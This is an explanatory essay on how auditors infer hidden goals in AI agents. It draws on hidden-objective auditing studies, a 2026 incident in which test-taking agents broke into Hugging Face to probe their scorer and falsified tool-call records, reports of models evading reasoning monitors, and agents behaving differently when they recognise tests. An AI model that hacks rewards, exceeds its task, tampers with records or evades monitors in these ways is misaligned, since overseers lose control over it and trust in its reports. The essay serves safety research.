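*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that agents can also fail because they lack ability, which makes it harder to judge their goals from behaviour. The agent in that study was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but it coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same. A recogniser could mistake a detour towards an irrelevant cue for evidence of a hidden objective.

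Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all available by early 2025. They could not test reasoning models systematically because those models often made up the environment's responses. An incident in July 2026 showed that more recent agents can be much more persistent, but a persistent agent may still not pursue its assigned goal in the intended way.

### Objectives planted for auditors to find

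Researchers can test an audit by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking people who don't know the objective to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training.

Researchers trained a language model on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

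Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

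Behaviour alone was therefore not enough in this test, but one team's failure doesn't show that it never is, and the teams may have differed in skill. The task is hard because a person who saw chocolate in an unsuitable recipe might notice something odd, but could connect it with other oddities only if they had thought of "please reward models" as a possible goal. A goal recogniser couldn't make that connection either unless someone had put the goal on its list.

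Later work has used language models as investigators. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave an AI investigator tools for questioning the same model and examining its internal features. The investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of single investigations, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

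*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Its AI investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read the answers. This result is more encouraging for audits based on behaviour, but the investigator could choose its questions, while a recogniser that watches an agent at work sees only the situations that arise. The researchers also knew what they had planted, so they could check the investigator's conclusions in a way that an auditor of an ordinary model cannot.

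### Inferring a motive after the fact

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did it. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days with records from about 1,300 agents.

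In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't give access to the flag. The agents soon worked out how the flags were generated, so they could produce the correct flag without completing the task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

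METR concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Part of the evidence was that some agents could already produce their flags and had no need to steal them, while others were sure their tasks were impossible and had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. Both groups still had a reason to find out how the scorer worked.

The other evidence was the agents' written reasoning. METR used AI analysts to label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could express several motives.

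| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the first two motives. The AI analysts judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR says the distinction is often ambiguous, because an agent could want other agents' records for reasons other than finding a solution.

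The agents' actions alone could have supported part of this conclusion. Some agents set up scripts that would report, after their own runs had ended, how the scorer worked. These scripts could help other agents, but they couldn't help the agents that set them up find their own answers. The agents also kept working after they had obtained their flags, which suggests that they didn't only want the flags.

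But the agent's actions alone would probably not have shown which of the two motives it had for joining the attack. An agent that wanted information about the scorer and one that wanted solutions could look for the same private records by the same means. The two goals would then have similar cost differences, so a recogniser would have to rely on their prior probabilities. A search for the scorer's code would have been better evidence of the motive, but it could only have happened after the agent gained access.

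A false belief also made the agents' goal harder to recognise. They thought OpenAI's scorer checked how they had obtained their flags, but it did not, so submitting the flag would have been enough. An observer who knew only how the scorer worked would have seen days of unnecessary work and, using the 2010 cost-based formula, given a very low probability to the goal of passing the test. The behaviour makes sense only if the observer also knows about the false belief, which the agents revealed in their reasoning and messages.

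The list of goals would also have needed some unusual entries. Some agents joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. One agent with a large remaining budget considered ending its run for this reason and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Others joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help, hoping to find something useful. That hope is hard to express as a set of facts that must be true at the end.

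The 60 and 30 per cent figures should be treated with caution because METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and the AI analysts sometimes accepted the agents' point of view uncritically. The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Nearly all the other agents were instances of an internal OpenAI model that METR could not query. METR therefore could not test, for example, whether that model would still look for a way in if it had full information about the scorer.

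### Actions, stated reasoning and activations

In the METR case, stated reasoning was in one respect more reliable than the record of actions, because agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the records, or about 7 per cent. In one test, a command that should have printed one word appeared to have printed another. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that an agent can tamper with the observations a recogniser depends on.

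The agents showed little interest in changing the record of their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would check their actions but not their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. Whether evidence is reliable may therefore depend on what an agent expects others to check.

The trading experiments show a different limit of stated goals. At the end of some runs, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. These answers matched the agents' drift scores. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, however, several newer models identified the correct goal but still failed to follow it, so an operator who relied on their statements would have missed the drift.

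Written reasoning may also become less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers told the model to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text, and reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

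Monitorability here means how much of the information that would reveal misbehaviour appears in a model's written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with previous models.

Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were also worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers. A looped Transformer passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without producing more text. The experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

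A monitor's report is weaker evidence of a hidden goal if agents rarely reveal that goal in their reasoning. In the file server example, the probability of the hidden goal H was 5 per cent after two changes that only H required. Suppose agents that pursue H reveal it in their reasoning half of the time, and the monitor wrongly reports such a statement in 1 per cent of honest runs. A report then raises the probability of H to 73 per cent. If agents pursuing H reveal it only 5 per cent of the time, the same report raises the probability to 21 per cent.

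The absence of a report is also less reassuring with the less revealing agents. It leaves the probability of H at about 5 per cent, whereas with the more revealing agents it lowers the probability from 5 to about 3 per cent. The evidence from actions is the same for both, so the recogniser is relatively more useful when agents reveal less.

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, could provide evidence about its goals beyond what it has put into words. Researchers can train a probe, usually a small classifier, to predict a fact from these numbers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes for information relevant to the goal, both before and after the agent reasons.

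A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not necessarily that it guides the agent's choices. An agent that avoids opening a server to outsiders has to represent the consequences of opening it, just as an agent that wants to open it does. Auditors can test whether the information matters by changing the activations and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Unlike goal recognition, probing and changing activations both require access to the model's internals.

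### Agents that recognise a test

Many of the runs an auditor uses to set β and the alarm threshold will be tests, and an agent may act differently if it recognises one. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models broke rules covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, and more often when they were unaware. They influenced this awareness experimentally, so the result is stronger than a correlation.

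A clean test record may be weak evidence of honesty if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent with a hidden objective acts on it in 20 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never recognises tests, the chance that it passes 20 tests in a row is about 1 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, the chance is 67 per cent. An honest agent would pass all 20 in either case, so a perfect record is strong evidence of honesty only in the first case.

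However, recognising a test doesn't always make agents behave better. The agents that METR investigated tried to deceive a scorer because they knew it would judge them. Most of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. They adapted to the checks they expected, and their expectations were partly wrong.

Monitoring an agent during real work avoids some of these problems, because the auditor sees how it behaves in actual use. But the alarm threshold may still come from tests in which the agent behaved unusually well or badly. An auditor could compare behaviour in tests and in real work by checking a random sample of real runs by hand, including runs that raised no alarm. If hidden objectives occur in 1 run in 1,000, though, a sample of 100 runs has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one.
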